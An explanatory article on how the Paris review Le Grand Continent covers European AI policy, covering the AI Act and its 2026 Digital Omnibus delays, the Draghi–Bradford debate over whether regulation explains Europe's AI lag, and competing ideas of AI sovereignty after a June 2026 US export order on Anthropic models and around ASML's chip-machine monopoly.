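# Le Grand Continent on European AI policy: the AI Act, competitiveness and sovereignty

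## What is Le Grand Continent, and which European AI rules does it write about?

Le Grand Continent is an online geopolitics review based in Paris. It publishes essays, studies, interviews, annotated speeches and short news items on European and world affairs. Its pieces on European AI policy cover the AI Act (the EU law that sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk), why European AI companies trail their American rivals, and how far Europe can keep relying on American models, chips and data centres. Outside contributors write many of the longer pieces, so the views in them are not necessarily the review's own.

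### The review and its publisher

Gilles Gressani, Mathéo Malik and Pierre Ramond founded the Groupe d'études géopolitiques in 2017 as students at the École normale supérieure, a selective Paris school for future academics and officials. The Groupe is a think tank, research centre and publisher. It began with a weekly newsletter and launched Le Grand Continent in April 2019. Accounts of the founding differ. In *Sans autre forme de procès…*, an early 2026 reply to a critic, the review's editors count Ramona Bloj as a co-founder and object that the critic leaves her out. Bloj is also an editor-in-chief and runs the review's development.

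Gressani directs the review and presides over the Groupe d'études géopolitiques. According to the Delphi Economic Forum, Gressani also teaches at Sciences Po and has sat on a Franco-German working group on reform of the EU's institutions. The French minister for Europe appointed Gressani to a committee that prepared ideas for France's 2022 presidency of the EU Council. The Groupe has an openly political purpose, and describes its work on its site as a contribution to "the construction of a geopolitical Europe". The editors are therefore likely to favour a more powerful Europe, whatever a given author thinks about AI.

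The editors say they built the review without a large patron, subsidies or advertising, and that it depends on its subscribers. In autumn 2026 subscriptions started at 8 euros a month, and the home page of Le Grand Continent marked some analyses as open to subscribers only. The publisher, the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, nonetheless works closely with the French state. Its *Rapport d'activité 2022* (2023) lists the foreign ministry, the strategy directorate of the armed forces ministry and the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, among its partners, but gives no sums. *Le Grand Continent, ou la géopolitique mondaine des petits Machiavel*, on the hostile blog letempsdessalauds, also names corporate partners of the review's summit in the Alps, including Veolia, Euronext and the missile manufacturer MBDA. The blog gets the founding date of the Groupe wrong, so its details need checking.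 Summit partners do not necessarily fund the review, but the connection is relevant to its coverage of European industrial policy.

The review appears in French, Italian, Spanish, German and Polish, though not every article is available in all five languages. The Spanish edition has published the whole review since 2022, when the Groupe set up a team of four between Paris and Madrid. The College of Europe writes in *Les débat du Groupe d'études géopolitiques (GEG)* that the Groupe was established in Brussels in 2020.

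The available readership figures are all self-reported, and none shows how many readers pay. The Groupe reported more than 12.5 million reads of its publications for 2022, three quarters of them in Europe. An undated page on its site gives the review's audience as over 300,000 visitors a month, and the editors cited several hundred thousand readers in their 2026 reply.

### Formats, and whose view they carry

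The site publishes articles in several formats, and the editors' role in the writing varies by format. The *brèves*, or short news items, are probably closest to the staff's own voice. They appear on the home page without an author's name, which suggests that the editorial team chooses the subjects and writes the text. But these short items mostly report events, which leaves little room for opinion.

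Studies (*études*) and commentaries on current events (*perspectives sur l'actualité*) are usually signed, and the argument is the signer's own. The editors influence a piece by choosing to publish it and often through the headline and short introduction, which editors write at most periodicals. In an interview, the guest is responsible for the answers, but the questions can show what the review thinks needs explaining.

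Doctrine pieces (*pièces de doctrine*) are the easiest to misread, because outside authors sign them too, even though the label suggests the review's own doctrine. The Groupe describes its doctrine publications as a means to gauge decision-makers' thinking or to "orient" it, and the label doesn't show which aim applies to a particular text. It seems fair to infer that the editors consider a doctrine piece important, but concluding that they agree with it requires other evidence.

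Under *archives et discours* the review publishes speeches and documents, often with a commentator's introduction or notes. On 30 January 2026 Sylvain Bourmeau, who directs the online journal AOC, published a long attack on the review, partly over this format. He accused it of giving a platform, without distance or context, to figures of the American technology right such as the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. The editors replied that they had never presented such texts as doctrine pieces. They print archives and speeches on sepia pages to set them apart, and they distort the portraits or graphics of neoreactionary authors with a visual "glitch". They also pointed to a print volume published with Gallimard, in which an introduction presents a separate dossier of Silicon Valley manifestos as material for study.

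The reply is a polemic by one party to the dispute, but its point about the formats is easy to check. The site does list doctrine pieces and archives under separate headings, though a reader who arrives from a search engine may not know what a sepia background means. For the AI coverage, this means that a speech by an American executive is evidence of what that executive thinks, and only the commentary around it can count as evidence of what the commentator thinks.

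### Two series and a problem with bylines

A series can include pieces in different formats. "Puissances de l'IA" (powers of AI), in the site's digital section, is the obvious series to look at. It includes a doctrine piece, Anu Bradford's *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), which argues for a course between technological self-sufficiency and submission to foreign suppliers. It also includes Storchan's *L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?* (2026), filed under archives and speeches, which presents the warnings of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Apart from the series, the two texts share little that would indicate an editorial line.

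The second series, "Capitalismes politiques en guerre" (political capitalisms at war), is in the economics section. Its title suggests an interest in economies that states use as instruments of rivalry. The series covers AI through its supply chain. Anton Leicht's *L'Europe détient la clef de la course à l'IA* (2026) appears here, where readers who follow only the digital section would miss it, because it is about ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

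The visible byline on each page gives the real author, but the metadata, the hidden fields that search engines and reference managers read, lists Louis Puel as the writer of both Bradford's essay and Leicht's. Puel is presumably the staff member who put the articles online. An automatic citation would therefore credit him with both essays, and might suggest that the magazine holds one position when the essays make separate arguments. The visible byline can also mislead in the archives format, where Victor Storchan signs as author of a text whose alarming thesis is Yampolskiy's.

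Bradford's essay came out of a fellowship at two institutes at the École normale supérieure, the Institut géopolitique d'études avancées and the Institut IA et Société, according to a note to the essay. The Groupe is based at the same school. Bradford is therefore closer to the review's circle than a contributor who simply sends in a text, though this does not make the essay an editorial.

### A short chronology

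The review has existed for almost the whole history of the AI Act. *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) gives the dates of the negotiations, and the European Commission gives those of the law's later stages. The table lists the review's dated articles alongside these dates.

| Date | The law | Le Grand Continent |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission presents its proposal for the AI Act | |
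| December 2022 | The Council, which represents the member states, settles its position | |
| 12 January 2023 | | An article on semiconductors, China and the United States, to which Leicht's essay links |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position | |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement | |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | |
| 2 May 2026 | | Storchan presents Yampolskiy's warnings about human replacement |
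| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, which delays and simplifies parts of the Act, enters into force | |
| 17 September 2026 | | Bradford on selective technological sovereignty |
| 11 November 2026 | | Leicht on ASML as a source of European leverage |

The right-hand column is only a sample. It leaves out, for instance, Plan Prométhée, a costed proposal for a French frontier AI laboratory that the review presented in 2026. It also includes no article on the AI Act from the years when the law was being negotiated, but this doesn't prove that the editors ignored it at the time.

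The publisher was interested in regulation as a form of power before the AI Act became law. In winter 2022 its law journal, the *Revue européenne du droit*, devoted an issue to "the paths of European power", and the Groupe's activity report connects the issue with strategic autonomy and regulatory power. The contributors included Didier Reynders, then the EU's justice commissioner, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. The sample shows only that the two essays on European strategy, Bradford's and Leicht's, date from after the Act's adoption and after its first major revision.

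### The AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mostly regulates how AI is used, so the same technique may carry no duties in one product and heavy duties in another. The Commission describes the law as having four levels of risk.

At the top are practices that the EU bans outright. The 2024 text contained eight of them:

- harmful manipulation and deception
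- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- the assessment or prediction of an individual's risk of committing a crime
- the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or surveillance cameras to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation to infer certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces

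The law includes exceptions or conditions for several of these bans. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 revision added a ninth, against AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

The next category is high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of the field it is used in, such as education, employment, credit, migration or the courts, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot or a lift. These systems are legal, but providers must meet strict requirements before selling them.

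Suppose, for example, that a company develops a program that ranks CVs and sells it to a large employer. The Act calls the developer the provider and the employer the deployer. The provider must first assess and reduce the program's risks, which might include marking down applicants with career breaks and so disadvantaging mothers. The training data must be of high quality to limit such discriminatory results. The program must keep logs so that someone can later trace how it produced a ranking. The provider must also prepare technical documentation for the authorities and clear information for the employer, and design the program so that a human can oversee it. Finally, the program must meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

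After the sale, the employer has to ensure human oversight and monitor the program in use, the provider has to run its own monitoring, and both must report serious incidents. The Commission's reason for these rules is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a rejected applicant may be unable to tell whether the rejection was unfair. These duties were originally due to apply to recruitment software from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027.

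The other two levels are much lighter. If the same employer puts a chatbot on its careers page, applicants must be told that they are talking to a machine. Similar transparency duties cover deepfakes and certain other AI-generated content. The Act adds no rules for the last level, which includes the employer's AI spam filter and most AI systems in use in the EU.

General-purpose AI models have their own chapter because a model that can write, translate and program has no single use that could determine its risk level. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025 and require the companies that provide these models to document them, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from part of the documentation duty unless they pose a systemic risk. Companies can meet these obligations by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent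 experts submitted to the Commission in July 2025.

The "systemic risk" category covers the most capable or most widely used models, whose providers must also assess and mitigate the risks the models create. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations chips perform. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take over 300 years to reach that number, and 10,000 such chips would take about twelve days. The threshold is convenient because developers can estimate the number of operations before a model is finished, but it is a rough proxy for ability because better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. The Commission may therefore designate a model below the threshold, and the provider of a model above it may argue that the model does not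 present systemic risks.

National authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems, including the recruitment program in the example. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces it for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. For prohibited practices, the Act as adopted allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other serious breaches, including those by model providers, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3 per cent.

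These rules apply to any provider that places a system or model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters, so they cover OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the French developer Mistral. An American company can still decide not to offer a model in Europe, and the Act gives the Commission no power to make it offer one.

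## Does the review blame regulation for Europe's lag in AI?

Anu Bradford, the law professor who wrote the essay on selective sovereignty, does not blame regulation for Europe's lag in AI. She explained why in the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' interview *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (2023), which also ran in Le Grand Continent in French, Spanish and Italian. The best-known opposing argument is from Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. His September 2024 report to the European Commission counts EU digital rules among the causes of Europe's weakness in technology, and a year later he asked the EU to pause part of the AI Act. The EU postponed that part in 2026. But Draghi and Bradford both put much of the blame on a divided single market and a shortage of investment.

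### The Draghi report on AI

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Draghi for the report in autumn 2023. It makes 170 proposals, according to a summary by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Draghi concludes that the EU failed to profit from the internet and is already behind on AI too. Since 2017, 70 per cent of foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many different products, have come from the United States.

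Draghi nonetheless sees AI as a "window" of opportunity, a phrase highlighted in *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024) by the Italian news agency ANSA. The opportunity is largely in industry, where a machine maker might use AI to design parts or detect faults. The German technology site heise online was gloomier, saying in the headline of its *Draghi competition report* that only niches remain for the EU. Draghi's proposals include more capacity in Europe's public supercomputing centres, easier access to it for AI companies, and a coordinated plan for AI in industries such as cars, energy and healthcare.

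Draghi counts around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He objects that the AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models above a threshold of training compute, which some leading models had already passed. He also complains that limits on storing and processing data make it expensive to build large training sets. National authorities, he adds, put their own requirements on top of EU law, above all on top of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation.

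The figures show that Europe lags in AI and has many rules, but they don't show that the rules caused the lag. The first duties under the AI Act applied in February 2025, five months after Draghi's report, so they can't explain who built the leading models between 2017 and 2024. Companies may have held back because they expected the law, though the Commission only proposed it in 2021. The GDPR is a more plausible cause, since it has applied since 2018. Many of the 270 regulators deal with telecoms and other network matters that have little to do with training a model.

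### Bradford's explanation

The interview with Bradford appeared in English on 17 December 2023, eight days after Parliament and Council agreed on the AI Act. The interviewer calls the charge that EU rules hamper innovation common "at least in the US" and invites her to explain why it is misguided.

Bradford accepts that Europe has produced few leading technology companies, but she thinks rules protecting users' rights have little to do with it. She names several other obstacles. One is that the EU has no fully integrated digital market, so a start-up in Lisbon can't expand to Germany as easily as one in Texas can expand to California. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, which summarizes her work, explains that even a common EU rule may not help much, because member states often apply it differently.

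Funding is another obstacle, because European start-ups depend heavily on bank loans, while American ones raise venture capital. A bank earns only interest if a start-up succeeds and may lose the loan if it fails, so it has good reason to avoid risky projects. A venture capital fund owns shares in many start-ups, so one large success can make up for most of its failures. European companies that need venture capital often have to look for it in the United States.

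Bradford adds that European bankruptcy laws favour creditors and make failure so costly that many founders avoid ambitious projects. Europe is also bad at attracting talented people from abroad. Many foreign students in the United States stay to work after graduating, whereas the Netherlands was preparing a law in 2023 that might have kept Chinese students out. When Bradford later set her argument against the Draghi report in a short article for ProMarket, she also listed Europe's less flexible labour markets. Her full argument is in a law review article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024), which traces the success of American companies to features of the American legal and technological system that the EU hasn't managed to copy.

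Draghi names many of the same obstacles. Heise's account of his report lists a lack of finance, skills and easy access to a large home market. A white paper by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) in the United States begins its list of Draghi's causes with energy costs, fragmented capital markets and poor conditions for venture capital. The bankruptcy and immigration rules Bradford cites are also laws, and her point about uneven national enforcement is close to Draghi's complaint about the GDPR. She defends laws that protect people's rights but criticizes other European laws freely.

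Opponents of EU regulation often cite company rankings in response to Bradford. Jamison (2025), in *Europe's Tech Strategy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, points out that 20 of the world's 25 most valuable companies are American and that the only European technology company on the list, the chip-equipment maker ASML, ranks 25th. He credits American capital markets, entrepreneurial culture and flexible regulation. Bradford also lists the first two causes, and a ranking of companies can't show how much flexible regulation contributed.

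A better reply is that regulation can contribute to Europe's lag without being the main cause. Bradford gives good reasons to think Europe would trail the United States even with looser digital rules, but complying with those rules may still be expensive. A small company pays for much of the same legal advice and documentation as a large one out of a much smaller budget, and the shortage of capital that Bradford describes makes the expense harder to bear. In a position paper on behalf of European AI companies, the European AI Forum (2025) lists the burdens it wants the EU to reduce, including compliance work, restricted access to data and rules that differ between countries. The Forum has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but its complaints are about burdens on AI companies specifically, while much of Bradford's evidence comes from the era of search engines and social networks.

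*How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) argues that American companies would keep most of the gains even if Europe cut its rules and raised more capital. When a European AI start-up succeeds, money flows to the American laboratory whose model it uses and to the hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest cloud data centres. Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and the German translation company DeepL has become a partner of Amazon's cloud business. This is a problem for Bradford's argument as well as Draghi's, since deeper capital markets might just produce more start-ups for American companies to buy or supply.

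*Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* (2026), published in the French review La Grande Conversation, also looks beyond regulation. It argues that Europe is too small and too slow in its contest with the United States and China, and that its companies concentrate their research on "intermediate" technology, meaning mature industries with limited room for breakthroughs.

### Was the EU right to regulate early?

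Bradford also defends the EU's decision to legislate while AI was still changing quickly. She argues that if governments wait, the leading companies become more powerful and harder to regulate. She admits that lawmakers can't foresee how the technology will develop, and recommends flexible laws that the Commission can reinterpret and adjust.

Regulation can also help an industry. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, describes one side of the debate as treating rules as a tool of industrial policy. On this view, rules can create markets, build trust in new technology and shape standards abroad through the "Brussels effect", Bradford's term for the way companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules. A hospital, for instance, might be more willing to buy a diagnostic program that has passed a strict European test.

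What happened to the AI Act after 2024 makes this defence harder to maintain. The law set dates for the high-risk rules before anyone had written the technical standards that providers need to turn general duties into procedures. For the CV-ranking program, a standard would specify which bias tests the developer should run and what to record. Under the Act, a provider who follows an official standard is also presumed to comply with the law. Without standards, each company has to work out the details and hope that the authorities agree.

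### The campaign for a pause

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. Draghi joined the call in September. MLex's *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR* reports that he wanted to pause only the high-risk rules, though its headline suggests the whole Act. He did not ask to pause the bans or the chapter on general-purpose models, which already applied.

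Many high-risk uses of AI are close to the industrial applications in which Draghi sees Europe's chance, so a pause in the high-risk rules might help a company that builds AI into surgical robots. It would do very little for a company trying to train a frontier model, which has to comply with the general-purpose rules and the GDPR.

In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), the European civil liberties organisation Liberties told the Commission in October to reject the calls "out of hand". It also wanted stronger assessments of the effects on fundamental rights, and wanted the EU to keep the Act's transparency duties.

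The Commission's proposal, published on 19 November 2025, linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, and capped the delay at 16 months, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). The official reason for the delay was that companies didn't yet have the means to comply with the rules, whereas Draghi doubted the rules themselves. His influence on the wider debate is easier to see, since Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank on digital policy, calls his 2024 report the turning point in the discussion of simplification.

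### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it later that month. The adopted law sets fixed dates for the high-risk rules, so they no longer depend on when the standards are ready.

| Rule | Date under the 2024 Act | New date |
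|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed fields, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems that are safety components of regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
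| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

Not every change helped companies. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that lawmakers shortened the six-month grace period the Commission had proposed for marking AI-generated content. A new ban also covers tools that remove clothes from photographs of real people.

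The lawmakers justify the changes in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, by saying that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also insist that the changes don't lower the Act's level of protection. The recitals appear in the Council of the EU's *Résultat de la première lecture du Parlement européen* (2026).

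Some of the relief is for smaller firms. The 2024 Act already gave small and medium-sized companies lighter treatment, such as simpler technical documentation. The Omnibus extends this to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to count as medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees. The aim is to avoid a sudden jump in obligations when a company grows. If the developer of the CV-ranking program hires its 300th employee, it can keep some of the lighter treatment, but the main duties will still apply to it from December 2027.

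The lawmakers also weakened the duty to train staff. Under the 2024 Act, providers and deployers of AI had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. The Commission wanted to drop this duty and ask governments to promote AI literacy instead, according to *EU Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters. The final text still requires companies to act, but only to take measures that support their employees' knowledge of AI.

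Other changes affect which products face the high-risk rules. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. For example, an AI system that only saves energy in a lift isn't high-risk just because it is part of the lift. The EU has also taken machinery out of the direct scope of the Act, and the Commission can add AI requirements under the separate machinery law. For medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can waive AI Act requirements where the sector's own law gives equivalent protection.

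### Did it fix the problem?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU only gave itself more time. She had argued before that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, so her complaint is that the EU left those demands in place.

She is largely right about the recruitment program. Its developer gets 16 more months and perhaps some simpler paperwork, then has to meet much the same requirements. Her verdict fits makers of machinery and other regulated products less well, because the narrower definition and the machinery exemption are permanent. The extra time could also be worth more than she allows. If the standards are ready well before December 2027, the same duties will cost companies less to meet. If they aren't, the EU will have to choose between a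 second delay and enforcing rules that companies still can't be sure how to follow.

Business has been unenthusiastic about simplification in general. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) draws on Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade associations, and reports complaints that the process is too slow, costly and complicated. Martynas Barysas of the employers' federation BusinessEurope said it was "drowning in the inertia" of technical negotiations. These complaints are only weak evidence about AI, because they cover about a dozen simplification bills on subjects from farming to defence, and another critic Stan quotes works for the chemicals company INEOS.

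Critics on the other side are more specific. Renaissance Numérique advised the EU not to slow down the regulation of AI, especially of high-risk systems. The delay means that a rejected job applicant has to wait until December 2027 for protection against an unfair program, even though the recitals promise to preserve the level of protection. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2025) warned before the Commission made its proposal that deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a setter of international norms. She prefers more investment and European digital infrastructure. In a report on the omnibus, the French Sénat describes the delay as a sign of how hard AI is to regulate and of a "relative failure" of EU decision-making, and notes that the institutions negotiated the text in a hurry.

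None of this settles the argument between Draghi and Bradford. The EU postponed the high-risk rules before they applied, so the delay can only spare companies a future cost, not undo any harm the rules had already done. The EU did not pause the general-purpose chapter, so the delay doesn't test whether lighter rules would lead to a European frontier model.

The GDPR, which Draghi wanted the EU to simplify radically, may provide a better test. The Commission put its data protection proposals in a separate bill, also called the Digital Omnibus, and some accounts treat the two bills as one. Stan's article, for example, describes the EU as already weakening the GDPR in July 2026, when that bill was still under negotiation. It had not passed by 19 November 2026, when a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions, academics and companies appealed to lawmakers in *Un an plus tard, une large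 coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by the French human rights league (LDH). The signatories believe the bill would seriously weaken data protection and the confidentiality of communications, and call the "race for data for AI" a pretext.

In *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification* (November 2026), the European Commission presents the two bills together as a clear path for developing responsible AI, including with personal data. If the data bill passes, European developers may find it easier to assemble training data, and Draghi would expect them to become more competitive. Bradford's account suggests that they would gain little while they still lack capital and a single home market.

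## What do its authors mean by AI sovereignty?

Three essays that Le Grand Continent published in autumn 2026 give sovereignty different meanings. For Anu Bradford, it means choosing which foreign technologies Europe can safely depend on. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is more interested in bargaining power, which he thinks Europe already has through ASML but wastes. Xavier Olessa-Daragon wants states to have their own advanced AI and to protect their people's ability to reason. His aim is hard to combine with Bradford's, because it requires something close to complete self-sufficiency, which she considers an illusion.

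### The cutoff of June 2026

Bradford opens her essay with a US order that made AI sovereignty an urgent question. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't separate US citizens from everyone else, so it blocked public access worldwide. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had negotiated new cybersecurity safeguards and testing procedures with federal agencies. This chronology comes from *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong that also mentions reports of similar pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

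Other accounts confirm the main facts. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) identifies the models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and says Anthropic had released them only days before. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, that access had ended globally. She described the shutdown as the first time Washington had effectively used what some had dubbed a "kill switch".

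European politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, responded by calling for AI sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the subject, spoke of "another wake-up call", according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026). Brookings also counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects.

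Washington's motive is less certain. The Centre for European Reform's *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* attributes the ban to fear of cyberattacks, which fits the fact that safeguards ended it. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* adds that, based on the reporting so far, the administration wanted to close Fable to everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were the easiest way to do it, which would mean Europe wasn't the target.

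### Bradford's selective sovereignty

Bradford is harsher. She argues that one sudden decision by the Trump administration showed that depending on American frontier AI is extremely damaging. Although access has since returned, she sees the episode as further proof that the United States is an unreliable ally. She therefore seeks a middle course between self-sufficiency and what she calls "vassalisation".

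The June order is good evidence that Washington can cut Europe off overnight, but weaker evidence of how much harm a cutoff does. Bradford writes that many European companies were already starting to rely on the technology, but the two models had been public for only a few days and the ban lasted 18 days. It would have done much more harm to a bank that had spent two years building its fraud checks around one model.

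The order also exposed a limit to the kind of power Bradford is best known for writing about. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, distinguishes "hard" sovereignty, which requires chip factories, computing infrastructure and frontier models, from "soft" sovereignty, which is based on law, standards and access to markets. It places Bradford's books of 2020 and 2023 in the soft tradition. Whether EU rules help or hinder innovation, they can't force a foreign company to supply a model that its own government has told it to withhold. According to Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, the Commission acknowledged in July that developers outside the EU produce most frontier capabilities, and that their availability often depends on opaque decisions.

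Selective sovereignty pursues parts of the hard version without paying for all of it. This is close to a definition from the Oxford Internet Institute. *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* (Ballesteros, Laux and Berild Lundblad, 2026) describes technological sovereignty as the ability to make meaningful choices about technologies without dependencies that lock Europe in. A country can meet this standard while importing much of its technology, as long as it could switch suppliers.

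Everything then depends on what Europe selects. A sensible test would compare the damage from a cutoff with the price of a European substitute, and the answer differs for each layer of AI:

- **Chips.** Europe will have to keep buying the most advanced ones. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* calls leading-edge production in the EU unrealistic in the near future, because it takes huge capital, a dense network of suppliers and the know-how of a small pool of engineers, mostly in Asia. Bruegel would rather make Europe indispensable to other producers.
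- **Cloud and data centres.** There is a stronger case for building here, at least for sensitive uses. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act contains a four-level test of how sovereign and secure a service is, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. The aim is that no supplier should hold a kill switch over sensitive public work.
- **Models.** This is the hardest choice, since a frontier model is expensive to build and quickly out of date. Mistral's models and the proposed French laboratory are the obvious candidates.

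Another option is to share the work with allies. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues for "coordinated specialization", in which countries outside the American and Chinese duopoly divide the work among themselves. This would suit Bradford's distrust of Washington, though a partner country's government and policies can also change.

Silicon Continent offers the best reason to doubt that Europe needs AI sovereignty. It argues that Americans have controlled most consumer and business software for twenty years, and that Europeans benefited from Maps, Gmail and Search even as Google made a lot of money. Poorer economies have always caught up by importing foreign technology, it says, so spending heavily on second-best substitutes could leave Europe further behind. Europe's dependence on American AI may be greater, but Silicon Continent considers it the same kind of dependence.

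The Oxford Internet Institute distinguishes AI from writing, printing and email, which nobody can easily take away, because access to frontier AI often runs through a few points that a company or government can close. This distinction doesn't fully answer Silicon Continent's argument, since Google could close Gmail too. But twenty years of using American software without trouble don't show that a cutoff would do little harm, and Europe now has an example of one. The case for a selective policy looks strongest where even a few weeks' interruption would be dangerous, such as in the cyber defence of a power grid, and weakest for ordinary office work.

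### Leicht and the ASML chokepoint

Leicht starts with what Europe has. He follows a supply chain from Oberkochen in southern Germany through Veldhoven in the Netherlands and Hsinchu in Taiwan to Abilene in Texas.

ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, assembles them in Veldhoven with mirrors that the optics company Zeiss makes in Oberkochen. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer, and the factory repeats this layer by layer until the chip is complete. Shorter wavelengths of light can draw finer lines, which lets a manufacturer fit more transistors on each chip. The finest patterns need EUV light, which glass absorbs, so the machine steers it with extremely smooth mirrors.

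In Hsinchu, the chip manufacturer TSMC uses them to produce processors for companies such as Nvidia. The processors end up in data centres like the Stargate site in Abilene, where developers train frontier models.

Leicht complains that everyone else along this chain gains more power from it than Europe does. Nvidia takes most of the revenue, Taiwan gains protection from hosting the factories, and the United States gains the strategic advantage of building the AI. He thinks they get European equipment at a very low price, while Washington dictates European export policy. ASML's most advanced systems cost hundreds of millions of euros each, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's invisible hand in the chip race*, so his point makes more sense if he is comparing the price with the power the machines confer.

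He also writes that ASML sells none of its EUV machines in Europe. The company broadly agrees about the present. Shilov (2026), in *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026*, reported in September that it had sold "absolutely nothing" there that year. But Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Europe's Semiconductor Paradox*, points out that the company was talking about current equipment sales, not all its European business. Europe does have some EUV machines. According to van Gerven, in *First commercial EUV tool is being installed on European soil*, Intel installed one for mass production at Leixlip in Ireland, and the Belgian research centre imec had received one before that.

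#### Turning machines into bargaining power

Leicht calls for a strategy to turn ASML's monopoly into geopolitical leverage. The most obvious tool is the export licence. Since 2023 the Netherlands has required licences to ship ASML's advanced machines to China, and CEPA's *Europe Doubles Down on Semiconductor Strengths* counts this as a source of European leverage. The Dutch government could in principle attach conditions to exports elsewhere. It might approve machines for a new American factory only if Washington promised not to cut off European users of American models, or chipmakers reserved part of their output for European data centres.

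Such a threat would work slowly. An order like the one of 12 June takes effect within hours, but a refusal to deliver new machines would leave existing factories running and existing models online. It would hurt American developers only once they wanted more chips than those factories could make. Stopping maintenance and spare parts would hurt sooner, but it would be far more hostile and would also reduce the supply of chips that Europe buys.

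The United States also has leverage over ASML because the company's machines contain American technology, as Dubach (2026) explains in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, a post on a personal blog. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, Washington can restrict goods made abroad if they use specified American technology. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from the Institute for European Policymaking, recounts that the Dutch government has faced American pressure since at least 2018, when it licensed an export of EUV technology to China and Washington objected.

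Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* is the best test of the chokepoint idea so far. Dylan interviewed former senior US and Dutch officials about the two countries' negotiations over export controls. ASML is a well-chosen case, because if any chokepoint gives a medium-sized country leverage, this one should. The interviews suggest that ASML gives little leverage on its own. But the negotiations were about keeping technology from China, so they don't show what would happen if several European governments together demanded access to AI.

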